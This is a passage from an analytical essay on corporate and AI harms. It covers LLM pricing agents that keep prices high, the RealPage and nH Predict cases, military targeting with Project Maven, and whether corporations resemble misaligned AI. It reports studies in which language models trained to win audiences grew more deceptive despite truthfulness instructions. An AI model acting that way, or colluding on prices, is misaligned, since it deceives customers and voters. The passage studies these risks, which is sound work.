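The problem nearly disappeared with five sellers, which is reassuring about large markets but less so about the many local ones with two or three. The two teams' results on patience are somewhat hard to reconcile. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by giving an agent a short time horizon, while Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits and saw almost no change. Perhaps an explicit horizon is more effective than a general preference. In any case, a regulator could not rely on a sentence in the agents' instructions to keep prices down.

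In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used an even harsher market, in which the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Most older learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language models that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. When the models read only a summary and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds, their prices drifted down towards the competitive level. A firm could therefore pick the more profitable setup without writing a suspicious instruction, and an inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions would miss it.

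All of these markets are artificial, with simple demand and no new competitors. Field evidence exists for older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with the software softening competition, since a station that was only pricing better should have gained even if its competitors had not adopted the software.

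### The RealPage litigation

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, that the software used this to set rents, and that some features limited price cuts. These accusations are more old-fashioned than anything in the experiments. Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

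The judge let the renters' case go ahead in December 2023. Inman's *2 multifamily operators settle in RealPage antitrust suit* (2024) quotes the central reasoning: no landlord would gain by contributing its data unless it knew that its competitors were doing the same. That looks much more like an agreement than two petrol stations watching each other's posted prices.

In May 2026, a federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any such data used to train it must be at least a year old. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Newsday.

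Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data cut the price rise from 22 to 7 percent, which gives this remedy some support. The American Antitrust Institute is more doubtful in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). It asks how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level, and points to the government's own allegation that the recommendations raise rents even when landlords don't accept them.

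Separately, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to a $359.9 million settlement with renters, more than a third of which will go to fees and expenses. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether they broke the law. The judge gave final approval on 15 October 2026, but the renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*.

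The formula for dividing the rest uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. On a competitive rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. Each tenant loses too little to notice or to sue over alone, but the number of tenants affected is enormous.

The payments, which average about $8.8 million per company, may also be too small to deter anyone. A hypothetical landlord with 10,000 flats at $1,500 a month would collect about $1.26 billion over the seven years that the settlement covers, and a 2 percent overcharge would be worth about $25 million. This is only a rough comparison, because the real companies vary a lot in size and property managers pass most of the rent on to owners. But it suggests that a landlord could have gained much more from overcharging than it paid in the settlement.

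### nH Predict and the patients who did not appeal

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

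The lawsuit became famous for its claim that the program has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appeals that patients won. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures are consistent with almost any error rate across all refusals.

They are much better evidence about u. If 998 refusals in 1,000 go unchallenged, nearly all the mistaken ones stand, however many there are. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* quotes the families' accusation that the company was counting on its patients being too ill or too poor to fight.

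A government inspection, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, provides better numbers. It examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies that cover about 86 percent of people in private Medicare plans. According to PALTmed's (2026) summary, the companies refused 12 percent of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and 95 percent of those appeals succeeded. At least 17 percent of all refusals were therefore reversed. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable until new medical records arrived, but it is hard to believe that most were.

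naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, handled half of the requests. AHA, the American hospitals' trade association, reports that naviHealth refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Patients who appealed naviHealth's refusals won 97 percent of the time.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the lawsuit's case. The inspection covered admissions, whereas the lawsuit is about ending care early, and naviHealth may have had different patients. The reversal rate for everyone else must also have been above 90 percent, and insurers would still save money by refusing care, so most of the problem would probably remain if nobody used nH Predict.

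The strongest evidence that the software mattered is that the people involved in these cases had very little room to disagree with it. Internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's prediction, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours.

UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge let the families pursue their claim that the company broke its contractual promises about how it would make decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over information about how nH Predict was built, whether it was meant to replace doctors, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. As of October 2026, the court had not decided whether the families could represent other patients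 or whether the program wrongly cut off anyone's care.

### Training a model to win customers

A manager chose naviHealth's target, but harm can also increase without anyone choosing it if a firm keeps whatever sells best and ignores why it sells. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about the news. Another language model acted as the audience and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions.

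After training, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9 percent, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent, while disinformation rose by 188.6 percent and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3 percent. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a product as silicone when the seller's description mentioned no material.

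These are relative increases, so even after nearly tripling, disinformation could appear in only a small minority of posts. Some of the errors were also minor, such as a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article gave 78. The larger weakness is that the simulated customers saw only the pitch, and no regulator was watching. Real customers can return a product that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time. The experiment is probably a better guide to one-off sales and claims that buyers can't check, such as those for supplements or investments, which are common in real markets.

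Human advertisers face the same pressure, and some lied long before computers existed. But a person who invents a fact usually knows they are doing it. A company that trains a model on last month's sales could raise its own h without any employee deciding to deceive anyone, which would also make intent harder to prove in court.

### Which risks large companies acknowledge

Firms might deal with some of these dangers unprompted if they recognised them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 risks from AI. Of the top 100 companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the risks, and the researchers estimate that the figure for the top 1,000 is 62 percent.

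Companies in the top 100 most often mentioned discrimination (41 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (35 percent) and fraud (29 percent). Only one mentioned the category that includes collusion between AI systems. None mentioned the concentration of power among those who control AI, or companies racing to release unsafe products, although a panel of 272 experts put both among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

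This study covers what companies say in public, and what they do may be better or worse. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 reported taking some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to tell which risk the action addressed. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when the researchers drew it. Still, one would expect this pattern if companies report dangers to their own finances and leave out externalities.

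Requiring companies to report more could help. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions and then cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

### How AI can reduce harm

The same four factors can move the other way. AI lowers h when it makes fewer mistakes than people and the firm doesn't use the savings to make more decisions. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists using AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 without it, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. AI can also lower u by catching wrongdoing. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover about $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Even in pricing, the older algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested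 mostly drove prices down to near cost, which benefits customers.

AI may make firms easier to hold to account. Fish and colleagues rewound their pricing agents, changed one sentence and measured the difference. Nobody can do this with DuPont's 1984 meeting to see what the executives would have done if the lawyers had spoken first. Human managers also avoid price wars, and the cleverer ones seem to be better at it, according to a survey that Fish and colleagues cite, but no court can rerun their decisions. Software that applies the same rule to everyone also leaves a pattern that investigators can measure. Investigators can use AI themselves. For example, Saeri and colleagues used a language model to sift 13,999 search results before human reviewers made the final decisions.

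All of this depends on outsiders getting access. The families suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for the order to disclose how nH Predict was built, and a firm that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to keep detailed logs, much as DuPont preferred not to study its own workers. A model's written reasons can also be misleading, which is why Fish and colleagues tested whether changing those reasons changed the price. Governments could require firms to keep detailed logs and let inspectors test the software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," and that a firm needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works.

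## What defence contractors contribute to war, and what AI changes

The world's 100 largest arms companies earned $766 billion from military customers in 2025, the highest total on record and 7.7 percent more than in 2024 after inflation. These figures come from *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a yearly fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

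Two companies that specialise in AI grew fastest. Anduril, which builds autonomous military vehicles, more than doubled its arms revenue, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, increased its arms revenue by 67 percent. But together they earned only $3.4 billion, less than half a percent of the total, and accounted for about 3 percent of the year's growth. Lockheed Martin alone earned $68.3 billion. The claim that defence contractors do more harm than AI is therefore mostly about missiles, aircraft and shells.

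Revenue is a poor guide to harm, though. An interceptor that shoots down a missile over a city counts towards revenue just as a bomb does. Targeting software costs little compared with the aircraft used to carry out its recommendations, so its effect on who dies could be much larger than its share of sales.

### What a supplier can add to a war

The broad definition of corporate harm includes every death from a contractor's weapons, even that of an invading soldier killed by a German shell that a Ukrainian gunner fired. Few critics would blame the manufacturer for that death. A fairer measure is the number of deaths that would not have happened if contractors had merely filled the orders that governments placed of their own accord.

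Contractors may influence those orders and the rules on using what they sell. In November 2026 SIPRI published *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. According to Valori's Italian summary, *IA militare e lobbying*, the report describes companies that exchange staff with governments, use personal contacts, join the forums that discuss new rules, fund research institutes, bring lawsuits and write conditions of use into contracts. Newer firms also promote the idea that the West needs their products to defeat its rivals.

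DuPont used some of the same methods on chemical regulators. Governments are often badly placed to resist, because officials change jobs frequently and few of them know much about AI. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun point out that states can keep the formal right to decide without deciding independently. This is a persuasive account of how companies could influence the rules, but it does not show how many weapons rules, let alone wars, would have turned out differently without these methods.

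A company that exports weapons cannot control the people who use them, and outsiders cannot always identify those people. On 21 May 2026 a strike near Baxaya, in northern Somalia, killed a pregnant woman and three of her children while the family was herding goats. According to The Rio Times' *Probe Ties Turkish Missile to Somalia Strike* (2026), weapons analysts studied photographs of the fragments for a British newspaper and identified a small guided bomb made by the Turkish company Roketsan. It probably came from a type of Turkish drone that Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Somalia's government all fly over the country. None of the three answered the newspaper's questions about who had dropped the bomb.

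A Turkish diplomat told the newspaper that his country's exports carry guarantees of compliance with international law. But as long as nobody admits to the strike, Roketsan is very unlikely to be penalised for it. The company therefore has almost no financial reason to be selective about its customers, according to the condition for profitable harm. Its arms revenue rose by 39 percent in 2025. Private shareholders are not to blame in this case, because Roketsan belongs to the Turkish state.

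A government can also come to depend on one supplier, or on suppliers from one country. Dagens PS's *Skattebetalarna finansierar vapen* reports, from SIPRI data, that the United States provided 58 percent by volume of the major weapons that European NATO members imported between 2021 and 2025. Ukraine relies on satellite links from Elon Musk's SpaceX and has faced restrictions on its access to the military version. The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry* notes that Musk holds Washington responsible for any disruption. An army at war could not easily switch to another network, whoever was responsible.

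### Whether arms sales cause wars

Defenders of contractors usually reply that governments decide on wars and companies only supply them. SIPRI's figures support this as an explanation of the recent growth in arms revenue. According to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026), European companies contributed the most to the increase. All 27 in the top 100 earned more than the year before, and some of the largest rises were at makers of armoured vehicles and ammunition. American companies, whose main customer is the world's biggest military spender, grew by only 3.6 percent. SIPRI ties the growth to demand since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The companies closest to that war grew fastest, as one would expect if it was driving sales.

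The history of American air strikes in Somalia also suggests that politicians matter more than suppliers. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives the number under each president:

| President | Air strikes in Somalia |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush (eight years) | 11 |
| Barack Obama (eight years) | 48 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 219 |
| Joe Biden (four years) | 51 |
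| Donald Trump, second term, less than a year and a half | At least 190 |

The number fell by more than three-quarters under Biden and then rose again. Presidents and their rules explain these swings much better than the arms industry does, since the industry did not shrink and regrow in that time.

Arms sales may still be harmful, because a war can raise sales and those sales can then make the next war more likely. This is hard to test. Countries buy weapons when they expect to fight, so purchases and wars would go together even if the weapons prevented some of the wars. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would need a change in supply unrelated to the buyer's fears, such as an exporter that stopped selling because of an election at home. The researcher could then compare countries that had relied on that exporter with similar ones that had not. Totals like SIPRI's don't allow this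 comparison, so they leave open whether selling weapons raises the risk of war.

Whether arms prolong wars is a slightly different question, and a longer war is not always the worse outcome. The war in Ukraine would probably have been shorter if Ukraine had run out of shells in 2022, but many people think a quick Russian victory would have been worse, partly because of what might have happened to Ukrainians afterwards.

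The industry's strongest claim is that good weapons prevent wars. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in November 2026 that the company's products are "built to avoid war", because an adversary who knows how much it would suffer will not fight. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* quotes this and his description of Palantir's employees as pioneers of an antiwar movement. Karp could be right, but evidence would be hard to find because nobody can count the wars that did not happen.

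But a weapon that deters an enemy can also make its owner more willing to go to war. In June 2026 Karp credited Palantir's software with American successes in Iran and Venezuela that he said had been impossible two or three years earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War* quotes him as saying that the cost was very low "to us in terms of lives and casualties". A government that expects to win with few casualties has less reason to avoid a war. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) adds the possibility that existing AI systems could influence states' decisions on whether to fight. If they do, "governments decide" would be a less complete answer for AI companies than it is for makers of shells.

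So the claim that contractors cause wars is unproven, and most of the evidence on recent sales is against it. It is easier to study whether their products change how many people a war kills, and the software Karp praised is the best-documented example.

### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning on drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google was the first big technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, describes two main parts of Maven.

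The first part is *computer vision*, software that recognises objects in images. Several contractors trained it on enormous amounts of footage to pick out people and vehicles. The second is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines the results with data from satellites, radar and written intelligence reports in a single display. A Pentagon official said in March 2026 that commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems.

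Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on Reuters, says that the system automatically flags possible targets such as military vehicles, installations and weapons stores, and that soldiers give final approval for using weapons. Maavak's *Garbage In, Genocide Out*, a hostile and rather conspiratorial blog post, says that by 2026 the system could also give a target's coordinates, rank targets by importance, suggest which munition to use and assess the damage afterwards. These details are broadly in line with the other descriptions.

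Recognising an object is much easier than knowing what it is doing there. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Intercept version of the investigation, reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

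If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have done the same. The person it alerted then had very little time to work out who was inside.

The requirement for human approval is also weaker than it sounds. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports a warning from the Brennan Center, a law and policy think tank, that commanders who are supposed to check AI-generated targets may become too willing to accept them. The employees at naviHealth were also officially in charge of the decision, but they had to keep within 1 percent of a program's prediction. Yet human approval keeps Maven outside the rules on autonomous weapons that governments have been discussing at the United Nations, because the UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

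The Pentagon has committed itself to Maven for the long term. In 2024 it signed a five-year contract to give the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a letter that Maven would become a "program of record", which means stable funding and use across the whole military (Reuters, reproduced by thewinepress in *Gray State*).

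### Speed, staff and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Maavak, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, which is one every 86 seconds on the first day and about 340 a day over the whole period. The Reuters story supports the general scale, describing thousands of strikes in the first three weeks. It also calls Maven the military's primary AI operating system.

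One source told the *Washington Post* that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had cut planning from weeks to nearly real time. This may well be true, but the first day's total is weak evidence for it. Armies draw up target lists long before a war starts, so a fast opening partly reflects that earlier work. A better test would be the number of new targets that planners found and approved after the fighting began.

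The effect on civilians depends on how an army uses the time that software saves. Suppose each target takes ten days of one analyst's work, so a team of 100 analysts clears ten targets a day. If software cuts the work to one day, the same team can clear 100 targets a day. Or it can stay at ten and spend nine extra days on each, looking for families and schools. Of the four factors, the first choice raises the number of decisions, and the second lowers the share that are harmful. The company that sells the software can truthfully advertise either result, but the customer chooses between them.

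The Pentagon seems to have put little of the saving into protecting civilians. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine at the beginning of 2025 and has hired nobody since. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has one person left working on civilian harm. A defence official said that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", which suggests that the Pentagon treats the software as a substitute for these staff. It is a poor substitute, because their job included investigating why civilians had died. The headline's word "swapped" may still overstate the link, since the cuts came a year before the war and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could have made them without Maven.

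On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. The New Republic says it killed 120 children, while Futurism gives a total of more than 175 students and staff. Nobody has established publicly whether AI helped select the school, though critics often cite Minab as an example of what AI targeting does. Maven might have flagged the building, a person might have relied on an old map, or software and people might both have contributed. The remaining staff at the civilian protection centre say they are not allowed to investigate.

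An investigator with access might be able to settle this. Karp has praised audit logs as a way for software to restrain governments, and if Maven keeps such logs, the investigator could use them to learn how the school got onto the list and who approved it. Until someone publishes the answer, Minab is strong evidence that the war killed children, but we can't use it to judge whether AI made that more likely.

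### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for the effect of AI in an earlier campaign. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026. Shabibi used Airwars' records of reported civilian harm from American strikes there to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article in The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated by dividing one row by another.

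| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

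The death rate per strike rose because a larger share of strikes hurt civilians. Strikes that hurt civilians killed between two and three people on average in both periods. The larger share is only weak evidence of worse targeting, because the numbers are small. If the true share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be chance.

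Maven could plausibly have contributed to that rise, since its purpose is to find more targets and strike them sooner. But The Intercept names several other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong. Some strikes in the "before" period also took place under the looser rules, which makes the before-and-after comparison even less reliable.

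Strikes fell under Biden while the Pentagon was expanding Maven, which is a further reason to doubt that Maven was the main cause of the earlier rise. An investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also points to the rules. It covered 884 air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*.

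A drone strike after Maven's arrival shows how hard it is for outsiders to assign blame. On 1 April 2018 an American drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a lift in a pickup truck. Members of a special operations task force had watched live video of people getting in and out, and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) quotes the military's inquiry, which found that the team had followed standard procedures, though some members were inexperienced. Better software might have prevented the mistake, or it might only have helped the team find the truck sooner.

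The death count is also uncertain. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, counting only the better-supported reports, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, so the study seems to use a looser standard. The American military had confirmed five deaths. A looser standard affects the total more than the comparison between the two periods, provided that Airwars applied it the same way to both.

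Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair but modest claim, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The Intercept itself says it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules would be far more informative, but only the Pentagon could do it.

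### Palantir's claim that its tools protect civilians

Palantir responded to the study by saying that superior technology is critical for avoiding wars and for protecting civilians when wars happen. This argument is worth considering, because an analyst who can see radar, satellite images and intercepted messages together should be better at telling a family from a group of fighters than one with only a blurry video. If strikes are going to happen anyway, better information could save lives.

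Somalia is a weak test of this claim. Palantir came in only after Google left in 2018, and the early software was much worse than what Palantir sells now. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Somalia may have been easier for them, since programmers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

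More recent evidence would be better, but there is less of it. American forces carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but the command responsible stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025. Without those estimates, harm is harder to detect, and Palantir lacks the numbers that would best support its case.

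TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Palantir asks people to believe that its product saves lives, but its customer withholds the evidence and has dismissed most of the staff who might have gathered it.

### Whether a supplier can limit how armies use its product

A company that dislikes what an army does with its technology can refuse to sell it or attach conditions to the sale. Google refused in 2018, when it withdrew from Maven. That may have satisfied the employees who had protested, but it affected who earned the money more than what the military could do. The Pentagon found another partner, and eight years later Maven was central to a major war.

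According to Maavak, Anthropic's safeguards barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the company refused to remove them. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use the technology as it needed, within American law. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Maavak doubts that the safeguards were the real reason for the order.

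The military kept using Claude in the war regardless, because it had come to rely on the model. Futurism cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran with the help of intelligence Claude had gathered. Anthropic was hard to replace at short notice, which should have given it bargaining power, but it could not stop the military from using the model during the opening weeks of the war. For a time, the president's order could not stop the military either.

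Even if Anthropic had won its dispute outright, little would probably have changed in Iran. Officially, people approved the strikes, so Maven did not count as an autonomous weapon, and bombing Iran is not domestic surveillance. The dispute tested whether a supplier could keep limits on those two uses in a contract. Because neither limit addressed the danger of a government bombing too much or checking its targets too quickly, the dispute did not test whether a supplier could prevent either.

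The order also showed other companies that they risk losing a large customer if they insist on limits. Suppliers that accept every lawful use run little risk of having to pay for the deaths that follow. Ted Chiang's point about customers passing over a benign AI applies fairly well here, since the Pentagon can look for a different seller.

It is not obvious that suppliers should have this power. The SIPRI report on the military AI industry lists lawsuits and contractual conditions among the ways companies shape public rules, and it warns states against leaving political decisions to them. It also notes that the developers of large AI models talk openly about the dangers of their products while presenting themselves as the only ones able to contain them. A private veto on killing appeals mainly to people who trust the company that holds it, and someone who admires Anthropic's two limits may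 not be as happy with limits that Elon Musk chose for Ukraine.

Governments could set the limits themselves when they buy AI systems. SIPRI recommends in a separate report that states build their commitments on responsible military AI into procurement and publish clear expectations for suppliers. A buyer could require logs of every recommendation the software makes and independent tests of how often it mistakes civilians for fighters. This would work best where the government wants restraint, and would have done little at a Pentagon that was dismissing its own civilian protection staff.

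Other countries are buying similar systems. In December 2026 Poland gave Palantir a $300 million contract to bring its software into every branch of the armed forces, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some European buyers may prefer the German company Helsing, which launched a rival to Maven in November. *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the product, which runs hundreds of military AI agents on the customer's own servers. Local hosting should make it harder for a foreign supplier to cut an army off in the middle of a war, as Ukraine has reason to fear. It would presumably also make it harder for the supplier to notice or stop a use it had forbidden.

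## Whether corporations are already the misaligned machines people fear

DuPont's medical and legal departments wanted to stop using C8, but the company kept using it for decades. An organisation can evidently do things that many of its members oppose. Some writers go further and argue that companies are already the dangerous machines people fear superintelligent AI will be.

### The strawberry picker and the slow AIs

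Chiang (2017) discussed an example from Elon Musk in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, more than five years before his McKinsey essay. In the example, an AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. He calls the ability to ask this question *insight*, and thinks corporations lack it too. Their managers presumably have it as individuals, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and they learn to accept whatever the market decides is good.

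Chiang argues that the technology billionaires who fear superintelligence assume it would stop at nothing because that is how they behaved themselves, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks their fears are probably genuine. He proposes that companies rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

Later that month another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, described corporations as very old, very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers. Since 1844 British law has let anyone register a company for a fee, and the company is a legal person separate from its owners. It pursues goals and can replace any of its employees. Whatever it sells, it must bring in revenue or go bust or fall to a bigger rival, so Stross treats revenue as the hidden goal all companies share.

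Stross is more careful than the phrase "slow AI" suggests. He says companies have several agendas, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge, which makes them less single-minded than the strawberry picker. He also dismisses runaway machine intelligence as close to a religious idea, but he doesn't conclude that new AI is safe. Regulators already struggle with slow companies, and he expects them to do worse with software that changes faster than the law. Uber, for example, had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

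### Why the resemblance does not make AI safe

Even if a company is much like a misaligned AI, AI may still add danger of its own. If a town's river floods every few years, and engineers discover that a planned reservoir would behave in much the same way, the town now has reason to worry about the reservoir too.

People who agree that corporations resemble misaligned AI draw opposite conclusions, as Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points out in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Some want much tighter control of companies. Others reply that companies have made humanity far richer with fairly minor side effects, so a misaligned superintelligence might be nothing to fear. The researcher Katja Grace has similarly cited corporations' track record as a reason to doubt the basic argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to her,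 argues that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company and therefore a better guide to what powerful AI might do. This correction is fair, but it makes the comparison less reassuring, because governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals.

It is debatable whether Chiang mistakenly treats the resemblance between corporations and misaligned AI as a reason to worry less about AI. Several readers defended him, saying he was writing about capitalism and used AI only to describe it. But he does say that the fears about AI reflect technologists' own lack of moderation and need not reflect a real threat, which is a reason to take them less seriously.

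He also criticises the idea of superintelligence itself, which he says is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. The usual reply is that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would still seek more computers, and might take land and electricity that people need. One harmless machine also wouldn't prevent somebody else from building a harmful one. This reply shows that an innocent goal does not guarantee safety, but it does not show how likely harm is. Chiang later also argued against the idea of AI improving itself without limit, in a *New Yorker* essay that Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

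### Scott Alexander's reply

In January 2018 Scott Alexander answered Chiang on Slate Star Codex and accepted most of the comparison. He argued that evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism whatever makes money and politics whatever wins elections, regardless of what else people value. Everyone at Facebook, for example, knows that people enjoy friendships away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

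Alexander objects to using the resemblance as evidence that AI fears are absurd. He compares it to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant. The comparison works, and one can take it further than he does. Stars prove that fusion is possible, but an engineer can't learn from them whether a particular power plant will work. Similarly, companies prove that a group of mostly decent people can pursue a goal that few of them would choose, but we can't learn from them whether anyone will build a misaligned superintelligence.

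He is also suspicious of explaining a belief by the believer's psychology. As a psychiatrist, he has seen people dismiss a patient's claim that her husband hates their children as a projection of her own feelings, and then discover that the husband was abusing the children. Some of the Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming have behaved terribly, but their behaviour doesn't affect whether the climate is warming.

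Alexander is right about the logic, but motives do matter to anyone who believes in a danger mainly because other people warn of it. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is a grave danger, and then a billionaire says that it is. If he had an 80 percent chance of saying so in a world where the danger was real, and a 20 percent chance in a world where it wasn't, then the probability after his warning is:

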